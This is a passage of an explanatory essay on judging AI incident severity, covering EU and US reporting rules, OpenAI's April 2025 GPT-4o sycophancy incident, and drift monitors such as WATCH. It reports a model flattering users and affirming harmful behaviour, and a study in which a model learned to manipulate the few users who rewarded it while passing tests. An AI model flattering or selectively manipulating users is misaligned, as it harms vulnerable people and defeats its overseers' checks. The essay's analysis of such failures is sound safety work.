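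The EU's incident-reporting duty, Article 73 of the AI Act, covers only high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reporting duty therefore applies to no systems before those dates, although the Omnibus did not postpone Article 73 by name and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an unofficial copy, gives a start date of 2 August 2026. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, listed incident reporting among the delayed duties when legislators agreed on the plan.

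The rules do not apply to systems already on the market by those dates unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Omnibus also sends some reports to the EU's AI Office instead of national authorities, including reports on many systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty under Article 55 of the Act, which the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that the Commission published a reporting template for these models in November 2025, based on its voluntary code of practice. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights.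 This deadline matches the code of practice and does not appear in Article 73.

### The two events under each rule

An ordinary chatbot or coding agent is usually not a high-risk system under EU law, and many models fall below the American computing threshold. The comparison below assumes that the laws cover both systems and uses the simplified alarm grid from above.

| Rule | Agent opens files, copies nothing | Ten million people lose $3 each |
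|---|---|---|
| Alarm grid | High while the agent is reading; no alarm afterwards | High by total loss, low by loss per person |
| CVSS 3.1 | 7.5, high | No score |
| SSVC (CISA version) | Attend | No decision |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident if it infringed fundamental-rights obligations | Unclear; possibly a report within two days |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No report, unless the agent also deceived its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk | No report |

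Most of the disagreement over the agent comes from whether a rule is based on potential or actual harm. An alarm is meant to prevent harm, so its priority depends on what will happen if nobody responds. An operator who catches the agent in the act has perhaps a few minutes to stop it from copying the files. By the next day it is too late, and the event belongs in an investigation instead of an alarm queue. CVSS is also based on potential harm, but it doesn't account for how much time is left to respond. SSVC adds some evidence of what attackers have actually done.

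The AI incident laws mostly require a report only after harm has happened. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones. Legislators probably prefer harm as the trigger because penalties depend on it, and both sides can verify a death more easily than a near miss.

Under the EU rules, whether the agent's access to the files counts as a serious incident depends on what they contain. Data protection is a fundamental right in EU law, and the General Data Protection Regulation counts unauthorised access as a personal data breach even if nobody copies anything. Opening patient records could therefore be a serious incident, while opening the designs for a new engine probably would not be, even if they were worth far more. In California and New York, even copying every file would not by itself make the event reportable.

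The rules also differ on whether many small harms add up to a serious one, as the benefits advice shows. A plant that measures consequences in money adds up its losses almost automatically. By that method, every extra hour of wrong advice costs $125,000, and stopping it after the first day saves $27 million. CVSS and SSVC can't rate the error because no one attacked anything. Even if an attacker had caused it by tampering with the assistant's data, the CVSS base score would be the same for ten users as for ten million.

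The American thresholds depend on both how serious each injury is and how many people are affected. A risk counts as catastrophic if more than 50 people face death or serious injury, although a single injury is enough if it results from loss of control or stolen weights. Financial losses could also reach the $1 billion threshold if each of the ten million people lost more than $100. The developer still would not have to report those losses, because bad advice on benefits is not one of the three listed kinds of conduct.

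Under the EU AI Act, one death or serious harm to one person's health is enough to make an incident serious. The Act does not specify whether $3 losses can add up to "serious harm to property". It also has a category for harm that spreads widely, the "widespread infringement", which is a breach of EU law protecting individuals that has harmed, or is likely to harm, their collective interests across several member states. The definition sets no minimum harm per person. If the wrong advice broke such a law in enough countries, the provider might have two days to report it, compared with ten for a death.

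Article 73 leaves it unclear whether that deadline would apply. Its third paragraph sets the two-day limit for widespread infringements but refers back to the duty in the first paragraph, which covers only serious incidents. On a strict reading, the limit would apply only if a widespread infringement also met the definition of a serious incident, and the benefits advice might not.

### Near misses

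In September 1977, eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling too early. But the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and after about 20 minutes they closed a backup valve. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, warned in a memo that the same event at full power could well have damaged the core. The Kemeny commission found that the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

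Nobody was hurt at Davis-Besse, so a rule based on actual harm would have excluded the most useful warning available. California's and New York's laws have this gap. If someone steals a frontier model's weights but has not yet hurt anyone with them, the theft does not meet the first trigger. The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger does not close the gap, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. New York's "reasonable belief" standard requires less evidence, but the developer must still believe that an incident meeting the definition has occurred.

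The deception trigger is the only one of the four that covers a near miss, but it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. Neither law specifies how a developer should judge whether catastrophic risk has "materially increased".

New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition. It included the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of safety controls and a model acting without a user's request, provided the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendments repealed that version.

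If developers had to report every event that might have led to harm, regulators would be as overloaded as an analyst with an overactive detector. Aviation shows that the problem is manageable, at least where people know what to look for. EU rules require pilots, air traffic controllers and others to report events that could endanger an aircraft if left uncorrected, generally within 72 hours, and include a detailed list of the types of event to report. AI has no comparable list. Regulators could start with a few well-defined events, such as stolen weights or an agent's unauthorised access to an outside system, and allow more time to report those that caused no harm.

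Reports would also have to reach the people who could use them, which the Davis-Besse memo did not. The Californian law, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, exempts incident reports from public-records requests and has the state publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year from 2027. New York will do the same from 2028. An annual total might show that incidents are becoming more common, but it is unlikely to warn another developer about a particular fault in time.

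## A serious fault judged minor: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, OpenAI received a warning in April 2025 about an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It released the update anyway because the measurements looked good. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should have corrected them.

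OpenAI published two explanations of the incident. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, released on 29 April, attributed it to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called that explanation "relatively thin". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) followed on 2 May with dates, a list of checks and a tentative cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) gave a third account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

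OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it started to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

### What the checks measured

| Check | What it covered | Result |
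|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which use fixed test questions | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of many candidate versions |
| A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version | Thumbs up and down, choices between paired answers, usage | Users liked it |
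| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model feels in use | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had already discouraged it in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its competitor Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made that research part of the release process.

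The accounts differ on what the testers knew. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version, called HH internally, too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem in the channel but never raised it in the formal review. If the employees are right, though, the warning was more serious than "slightly off" suggests.

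### Why the numbers won

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". The testers had no figures for how often the model flattered people or how much damage that might do. But the A/B test produced commercially attractive figures. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure inside the company.

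However, the A/B test was a poor check on this fault. The update had added a reward for answers that users liked, and the test counted how many answers users liked. A model trained to please people will probably do well on such a test whether or not its answers are good for them. The result also didn't contradict the testers, who had never claimed that users would dislike the model.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. Sycophancy also increased users' trust in the models. The A/B test of the GPT-4o update therefore could not distinguish a better model from a more flattering one, since either could raise approval.

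The baseline was also a problem. An A/B test compares a new version with the one already in use, which was presumably the March version, known as GG. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. If GG already flattered people, a comparison with it would understate how far HH had drifted from the intended behaviour. OpenAI rolled back only as far as GG, because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

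### Why the severity was hard to see

Most of the answers were only slightly wrong. When a user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". A friend might say the same, and nobody would call it dangerous. The fault shows only when someone reads many answers and sees that ChatGPT praises every idea.

Some individual answers were much worse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations about going hungry when asked by a user posing as someone with an eating disorder. These were no more flattering than the reply about the cafe, but they could do far more harm because someone with an eating disorder is more vulnerable.

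A small test group contains few people with signs of psychosis or mania. After it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of either. At that rate, a test group of 10,000 would include seven of them, while 500 million weekly users would include 350,000. If all seven switched from thumbs-up to thumbs-down, approval would fall by 0.07 percentage points, and a one-point gain among everyone else would hide the change. A thumbs-down also counts the same whether the answer was dull or dangerous, and a user whose delusion the chatbot is encouraging may well give it a thumbs-up.

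The 0.07% may also understate the share of people at risk. Mental-health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking were among the most vulnerable, and that studies put them at 5% to 15% of the population. The journalists found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine people went to hospital and three died. HH was in use for less than a week, so these cases are better evidence of how much harm an overly agreeable chatbot might do than of what this update did. They also can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

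Five months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had produced a more worrying version of the fault in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and some rated it highly if it encouraged them. The model learned to give such encouragement within a few rounds of training. When only 2% of users rewarded it, the model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and still gave the other 98% sensible advice.

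Those descriptions hinted that the person was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, so such people were fairly easy to recognize. Even so, the result suggests OpenAI was lucky that HH flattered nearly everyone, because its most vocal users noticed within two days. They would probably have missed a model that flattered only one person in fifty. A standard sycophancy test might have missed it too, because the manipulative models that Williams and colleagues trained often scored little worse than before training.

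### How good is the explanation?

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards from several sources. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its other changes included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

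An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight on users' ratings, the combined rewards are

candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.6w = 0.8 − 0.2w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w.

The candid answer scores higher when w is 0.3, by 0.74 to 0.69, but the flattering answer scores higher when w is 0.5, by 0.75 to 0.70. The two tie at 0.4, so a modest change in w can reverse which answer training encourages, even though the scores each signal gives the answers stay the same. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

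The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI inferred it after the fact. It normally tests adjustments separately before combining them, and it says each of these changes "had looked beneficial individually". Those tests didn't measure sycophancy, so they could not have shown whether any single change made the model more flattering. OpenAI calls the explanation an "early assessment" and says each change "may have played a part". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams examined what went into HH and concluded that the cause was too much weight on exchanges that users liked. That is more definite, but they don't describe an experiment that supports it.

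To test every combination of the three named changes by retraining, OpenAI would need eight versions of the model. It already had the version with all three changes and perhaps the one with none. The rollback replaced the whole model, so it doesn't show whether any particular change caused the fault. It is also slightly weaker evidence against the update as a whole, because OpenAI had changed the system prompt the night before. The case against the thumbs-up reward therefore rests on its having appeared together with the fault and on a credible mechanism linking the two.

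The new reward also cannot be the whole origin of the sycophancy if Altman was right that GG was already too sycophantic. The two accounts of the user ratings are hard to reconcile as well. The first describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a routine part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the second presents the reward based on them as an addition in the April update. OpenAI may have used the ratings differently before then.

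*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Meta's report on its social chatbots, supports part of the explanation. It describes a small study of models that predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up. Users often gave one at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common, so training directly on these predictions risked rewarding flattery. Meta used the predictions only as an extra score when choosing training examples. The study shows that the mechanism can arise elsewhere, but it doesn't report how much sycophancy resulted.

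Another Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found that people's preference for agreement varied with the dataset and the user's claim. It measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one in three public datasets. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in the third, and people often favoured agreement where the user was right. But in Chatbot Arena, which most resembles ChatGPT's ratings because it collects votes from ordinary users, the gap was 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, where flattery is likely to do the most damage.

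Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results also make memory a more plausible cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Across 14 models, the researchers found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. Because they changed only the context, this is better evidence than OpenAI offered for any of the causes it suspected. However, they did not test the memory system in the April update.

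Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected several critical responses in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. John Pressman argues that OpenAI disclosed too little for outsiders to tell a deployment mistake from a much deeper problem. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, thinks any use of thumbs-up data is risky. Emmett Shear, briefly the company's interim chief executive in 2023, opposes any training rewards that come from users. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI never promised to stop using such rewards.

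### What can now block a launch

Before the incident, OpenAI tested for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, and the results seldom decided whether a model went out. In May 2025, OpenAI said that it would change its safety review so that hallucination, deception, reliability and personality could all block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on the strength of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to:

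- add sycophancy tests to its release process;
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- let volunteers try some models before release;
- test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

Under the first commitment, OpenAI could have stopped HH because of the testers' concerns alone. It did not say how serious those concerns would have to be, or who would decide. Mowshowitz would give the testers a veto that stands until someone persuades them to lift it. Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting the results of automated evaluations and A/B tests outweigh the testers' concerns. But a veto could also block updates over harmless changes of tone, and OpenAI has not published how often its testers have raised false alarms.

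OpenAI did later add sycophancy tests. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, gives the latest GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. By October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* had added an evaluation of emotional reliance. These figures are good evidence that OpenAI now measures sycophancy, but they don't show whether a bad score would stop a release. In May, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, had asked what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one (*Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*). *GPT-5s Are Alive* also raises the concern that training against obvious flattery may leave a subtler kind that users don't notice.

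Many users then complained that GPT-5 had lost the personality they were attached to, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-4o had just scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy as GPT-5. In October 2025, Altman promised an optional version of ChatGPT with more of what people had liked about GPT-4o.

That same month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. HH had won its A/B test on measures that included daily return.

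## Telling harmless drift from harmful drift: the WATCH monitor

GPT-4o became more sycophantic because OpenAI changed it. A model can also get worse when nobody changes it, because the cases it receives stop resembling the ones it learned from. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hospital model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For simplicity, the model's only input is age.

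Suppose the hospital starts to admit more young adults. The training data included plenty of them, and their risk is low and easy to predict, so the model keeps working and no alarm is needed. If the hospital admits patients much older than those in the training data, the predictions may be little better than guesses. If a new microbial strain appears that is especially severe in children, the model will underestimate their risk, even though the mix of ages hasn't changed.

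All of these are distribution shifts, which are differences between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes, but the chance of each outcome Y for a given input, P(Y | X), stays the same. The additional young adults and the much older patients are both examples of covariate shift, although only the older patients cause problems. In a concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, as it does with the new strain.

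Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH to ignore the young adults, who would set off a monitor that detects any change. It is meant to raise an alarm for both the older patients and the new strain, and to tell them apart because the repairs differ. The hospital needs more data on old people to handle the older patients, but the new strain has made its existing records of children out of date, and collecting more of the same kind would not help.

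### From a prediction to a p-value

WATCH starts with a trained model and a calibration set of cases that the model did not train on but whose outcomes are known. It gives each case an anomaly score, called a nonconformity score. When the model predicts a quantity, the score is usually the size of the error, |y − ŷ|, where y is the true value and ŷ is the predicted one.

When a new patient's outcome becomes known, WATCH compares that patient's score with the n calibration scores and calculates a conformal p-value:

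p = (number of larger scores + u × number of equal scores) / (n + 1).

The count of equal scores includes the new score itself, and u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. Suppose there are 99 calibration patients and the model made a larger error on nine of them than on the new patient. If none of the other errors equals the new patient's, p is (9 + u)/100, which is between 0.09 and 0.10.

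If nothing has changed, the p-values are independent of each other and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of all patients will have a p-value of 0.1 or less. One small value is therefore weak evidence of a change. Small values become common if the model's errors grow, and the monitor has to accumulate evidence over many patients to detect this.

### Betting that something has changed

A conformal test martingale, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, accumulates the evidence as winnings in a game. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each p-value before it is known. Each result multiplies the gambler's wealth by

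h(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where the gambler chooses ε from −1, 0 and 1. With ε = −1, the bet pays when p is below 0.5, and with ε = 1 it pays when p is above 0.5. Choosing 0 means sitting out. If p-values are spread evenly, the average of h is exactly 1 for every choice, so no strategy makes money on average. A martingale is a process with this property: its expected next value is always its present value.

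If every p-value is 0.1 and the gambler always picks ε = −1, each bet multiplies the wealth by 1 + 0.4, or 1.4. Wealth is about 5.4 after five patients, 28.9 after ten and 79.4 after thirteen, and it passes 100 at the fourteenth.

WATCH raises an alarm when wealth reaches a chosen multiple c of its starting value. If nothing has changed, the probability that this ever happens is at most 1/c. If it were higher, a gambler who planned to stop at that multiple would have an expected wealth of more than c × 1/c = 1 times the starting value, which is impossible in a fair game. With c = 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. If a monitor instead had a separate 1% chance of a false alarm at every step, the chance of at least one would grow the longer it ran.

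No single patient can set off the alarm, however unusual, because each observation can multiply wealth by at most 1.5 and wealth therefore takes at least twelve observations to reach 100. As a result, the method detects drift well but is poor at detecting isolated anomalies.

The fourteen-patient example also assumes that the gambler knew which way to bet. A gambler who split the starting wealth equally among the three choices of ε, and left it there, would pass 100 at the seventeenth patient. WATCH instead moves wealth between the bets as results come in. It also guarantees that wealth never falls below 0.2, which helps if a shift comes after a long quiet period in which a bolder gambler would have lost nearly everything.

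Prinster and colleagues add a second rule, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, for operators who would accept an occasional false alarm in return for faster detection. It guarantees only that the average wait for a false alarm is at least c observations.

### Adapting to mild shifts

The standard version of this test raises an alarm about the young adults, even though the model predicts their outcomes better than other people's. Suppose half the calibration patients are young and half are old, and the model's error is larger for every old patient than for any young one. A new young patient with a typical error for that age then has a p-value of about 0.75, because all the old patients and half the young ones have larger errors. If 90% of new patients are young, high p-values become common, and a gambler who bets on them wins enough to trigger the alarm.

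WATCH corrects for this by weighting the calibration patients. Each one's weight is proportional to

w(x) = g(x)/f(x),

where f(x) is how common such patients were before and g(x) is how common they are now. In the example, the young go from 50% to 90% and get a weight of 1.8, while the old go from 50% to 10% and get 0.2. With 100 calibration patients, the typical young patient's p-value is now about (25 × 1.8 + 50 × 0.2)/100, or 0.55. Across all the new patients, the p-values are evenly spread again and the gambler stops winning.

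Nobody knows f and g exactly, so WATCH trains a classifier to tell earlier inputs from recent ones and calculates the weights from its output. This works only if the calibration set contains enough patients like the new ones. For example, if the set has no patients over 80, reweighting can't make it resemble a ward of 90-year-olds.

WATCH also deliberately lowers the p-value when a new patient is so unlike the calibration set that the only prediction range it can guarantee includes every possible answer. That range is certain to contain the right answer but is useless, so without this adjustment the monitor might treat the case as harmless.

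### Naming the cause

A second martingale runs alongside the main one and examines only the inputs. Its nonconformity score is based on how far a new input is from its nearest neighbour among the earlier ones, so it doesn't use outcomes at all. When its wealth passes a threshold, WATCH starts to reweight the calibration set. The two results together give the diagnosis:

| Input-only test | Main test | Diagnosis |
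|---|---|---|
| No shift | No alarm | No shift detected |
| Shift | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, such as more young adults |
| Shift | Alarm | Extreme covariate shift, such as much older patients |
| No shift | Alarm | Concept shift, such as the new strain |

The diagnosis of extreme covariate shift is less certain than it looks in the table. The main test checks both that P(Y | X) is unchanged and that the weights are right, so an alarm means that at least one of these assumptions is false. If older patients arrive in the same month as the new strain, both tests react and WATCH reports an extreme covariate shift, even if it could have adapted to the change in age alone.

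A single cause can also produce both signals. During an epidemic, a larger share of patients have the disease, so more patients have a fever, which changes P(X). A patient with a fever is also more likely to have the disease, which changes P(Y | X). WATCH would probably classify this as a covariate shift if both changes were large enough to detect.

Whether a shift counts as extreme also depends partly on the classifier the monitor uses to estimate its weights. In one simulation, Prinster and colleagues used logistic regression, which could not separate the earlier inputs from the later ones, and WATCH raised an alarm. When they used a small neural network instead, WATCH adapted to the same shift and raised no alarm.

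### What the experiments found

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on real datasets with shifts they introduced. One was the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which has about 33,000 records of Americans' healthcare use. They fed the monitor 3,000 cases and, after the 500th, began to pick younger and better-educated people more often. The model gave each person a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. After the change, the unweighted method's ranges were right more than 90% of the time, but its monitor still raised an alarm. WATCH narrowed its ranges, kept them right about 90% of the time and raised no alarm. These are averages over 200 repetitions. The results were similar on bicycle hire records, where the shift was towards colder and windier days, and on data about superconductors.

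They then tested the boundary between mild and severe drift with small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, some with altered brightness. When over half of the photographs were clean and the rest only slightly altered, the standard martingale raised an alarm and WATCH did not. At a middle level of alteration, with 40% clean, WATCH's wealth rose without reaching the threshold. At the highest level, with 30% clean, WATCH raised an alarm.

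On the slightly corrupted photographs, WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the standard martingale, with an average of 12.2 against 34.3 across all types of corruption. It also detected the most severe corruption sooner, after 130 images instead of 170. However, it had slightly more missed alarms at the mildest level, 6.6 against 5.9.

The evidence for the diagnoses is weaker. On the healthcare data, the two martingales followed the patterns in the table for a mild covariate shift, an extreme one and a concept shift. But the published curves are averages over 200 runs, so they don't show how often a single run would give the wrong diagnosis, and a hospital would have only one run. The experiments also didn't mix covariate and concept shifts, which is where the diagnosis is most likely to fail.

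### An assumption added later

The 1/c bound requires p-values that are independent when the monitor's assumptions hold. In early versions of the paper, Prinster and colleagues claimed that weighted p-values always have this property if the weights are exact. They withdrew that claim in a later revision and added a condition they call bag sufficiency, under which each new observation may depend on the earlier values but not on their order. They found the gap while using the language model Claude Opus 5 to review the theory.

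The counterexample has three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are fair coin flips. If they differ, the third always equals the second. If they match, the third is another fair coin flip. Each p-value is uniformly distributed on its own, but a low second p-value makes a low third one more likely. A gambler who bets on a low third p-value whenever the second is below 0.5 multiplies the stake by 13/12 on average, an 8.3% gain in a game that should be fair, so the 1/c bound no longer holds.

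WATCH's main test assumes independent observations, which satisfy bag sufficiency, so the correction does not change the experiments. But the assumption could easily fail in practice. For example, if the hospital fed in hourly readings from the same patients, each reading would depend on the previous one.

The software also departs from the theory because, to save computation, WATCH stops adding cases to the calibration set once it starts to reweight. All later p-values then depend on the same calibration patients, so they are not fully independent. Prinster and colleagues point out that the guarantee would hold with a new calibration set for every observation, or with one so large that its scores matched the true distribution. With a few hundred calibration patients, the 1% is best treated as an approximation.

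### Harm as a rise in risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, define harm more directly. An operator chooses a loss, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The model's risk, in their sense, is its average loss. A shift is harmful only if

risk now > risk before deployment + tolerance.

Their monitor calculates an upper limit for the old risk and a lower limit for the present one, and raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than the tolerance. For example, a model that made errors on 10% of 1,000 test cases might have an upper limit of 12.5%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the monitor raises an alarm once the lower limit for the present error rate is above 17.5%. Like WATCH, the method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and it allows the data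 to keep drifting while the monitor runs.

This definition can capture severity because the loss can weight some errors more heavily than others. A hospital could count a missed case of sepsis as 50 times worse than a false warning, and the monitor would then track something close to expected harm. WATCH has no such setting, and treats a shift as benign if reweighting keeps the prediction ranges at their stated reliability, whatever the consequences of an error. It can even raise an alarm because the ranges contain the true value more often than stated.

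Measuring the loss also avoids judging how serious a change is by how it looks. Podkopaev and Ramdas altered handwritten digits in several ways and set a tolerance of ten percentage points. Shifting a digit sideways is arguably the least disruptive of these changes to a person, but it harmed the model most. Of three levels of fog added to photographs, only the thickest was consistently harmful.

An average can still hide severe harm to a small group, as the approval ratings for GPT-4o did. If children are 2% of patients and the error rate among them jumps from 5% to 55%, the overall rate rises by only one percentage point. A monitor with a five-point tolerance would not react to the new strain. The hospital could track children separately, but it would have to think of doing so beforehand.

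### The dispute over conformal martingales

Podkopaev and Ramdas also use simulations to criticise conformal martingales. They used a classifier for two groups and varied the share of cases from one of them, which was 25% in the original data. When the share was 75% from the first day, accuracy was more than ten points lower, but the martingales didn't grow, because they compared the new cases only with each other. Even when the first 100 cases came from the original data, the martingales missed the change in many runs.

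Slow drift was another problem. The martingales behaved similarly when the share rose gradually from 10% to 45%, which does little harm, and from 50% to 85%, which does a lot. Their wealth can also fall again after a shift has lasted for a while, because the new data have become part of the comparison and count as normal.

WATCH partly addresses this problem. Its calibration set comes from before deployment, so it can still detect a shift on the first day. It also stops adding cases to that set once the input-only test detects a change. But a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged never triggers that test, so WATCH could keep adding shifted cases and come to treat a slow shift as partly normal.

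Prinster and colleagues reply mainly by comparing speed, measured as the number of cases each method needed to detect a concept shift in the same data. The first pair of columns shows results when the chance of ever raising a false alarm is limited to 1%. The second pair shows results under the weaker guarantee of an average of 20,000 cases before a false alarm.

| Dataset | WATCH, 1% limit | Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1% limit | WATCH, weaker guarantee | Podkopaev and Ramdas, weaker guarantee |
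|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare survey | 115.8 | 536.6 | 102.1 | 111.3 |
| Bicycle hire | 190.0 | 602.5 | 155.6 | 154.3 |
| Superconductors | 173.2 | 802.9 | 142.8 | 192.9 |

Under the strict limit, WATCH detects drift three to five times faster than its rival. This matters in a hospital, where a delay of a few hundred patients could mean weeks of wrong predictions. Under the weaker guarantee, most of this advantage disappears, and on the bicycle-hire data the two methods detect drift equally fast. WATCH still takes much less time to run. On the healthcare data it took 0.73 seconds and its rival took 82, because the rival starts a new test at every case.

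The comparison doesn't show which definition of harm is better. Prinster and colleagues set the tolerance to zero to make the methods comparable, which removes the feature Podkopaev and Ramdas care most about. With a tolerance of five points, Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor would be even slower, but it would also ignore changes too small to matter. Speed matters more when errors are dangerous from the first case, while a tolerance is more useful if each alarm leads to an expensive retraining.

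### When the true outcomes are missing

Both methods require labels, meaning each patient's true outcome. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow labels to arrive late, or for only some cases. But *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that labels usually aren't available when a monitor has to detect a shift, which rules out many established methods.

One solution is to use predicted errors in place of true ones. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), by researchers at JPMorgan Chase, does this by building on Podkopaev and Ramdas's approach. It calibrates the alarm threshold so that the false-alarm limit holds even when the predictions are imperfect. The method worked on several kinds of shift in real data. It probably would not catch the new strain, though, because if the model's inputs for the children look the same as before, the predicted errors will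 too.

Another solution is to assume more about the shift. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) covers the case where the share of each class changes but the typical inputs within each class do not. If sepsis becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same, the change can be detected from the mix of symptoms across patients, without any diagnoses. A strain with new symptoms would break the assumption.

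Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, also diagnose causes without labels, for an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. They run one martingale on the camera images and another on the system's outputs. A worn camera makes the images grainier but should not change the distribution of steering errors. A new airport changes both, because the runway has a different width. Engineers would replace the camera in the first case, and collect data and retrain the system in the second.

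Their gambler bets that a neural network can tell recent data from old data. A right answer multiplies wealth by about 1.46 and a wrong one by about 0.54, so thirteen right answers in a row are enough to reach 100. In a flight simulator, the monitor detected camera noise after an average of 14.9 rounds and a new airport after 21.7. A standard conformal martingale took 38.1 and 62.8 rounds. Neither method named the wrong cause or raised a false alarm in 100 trials. But the experiment tested only the two shifts that the monitors were built for, and an unanticipated cause would get one of those two labels or none.

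### Dividing the blame

These monitors select one cause from a short list. When several things change together, an engineer may want to know how much each contributed. The usual tool is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. A participant's Shapley value is the average amount they add when they join, taken over every order in which the participants could join.

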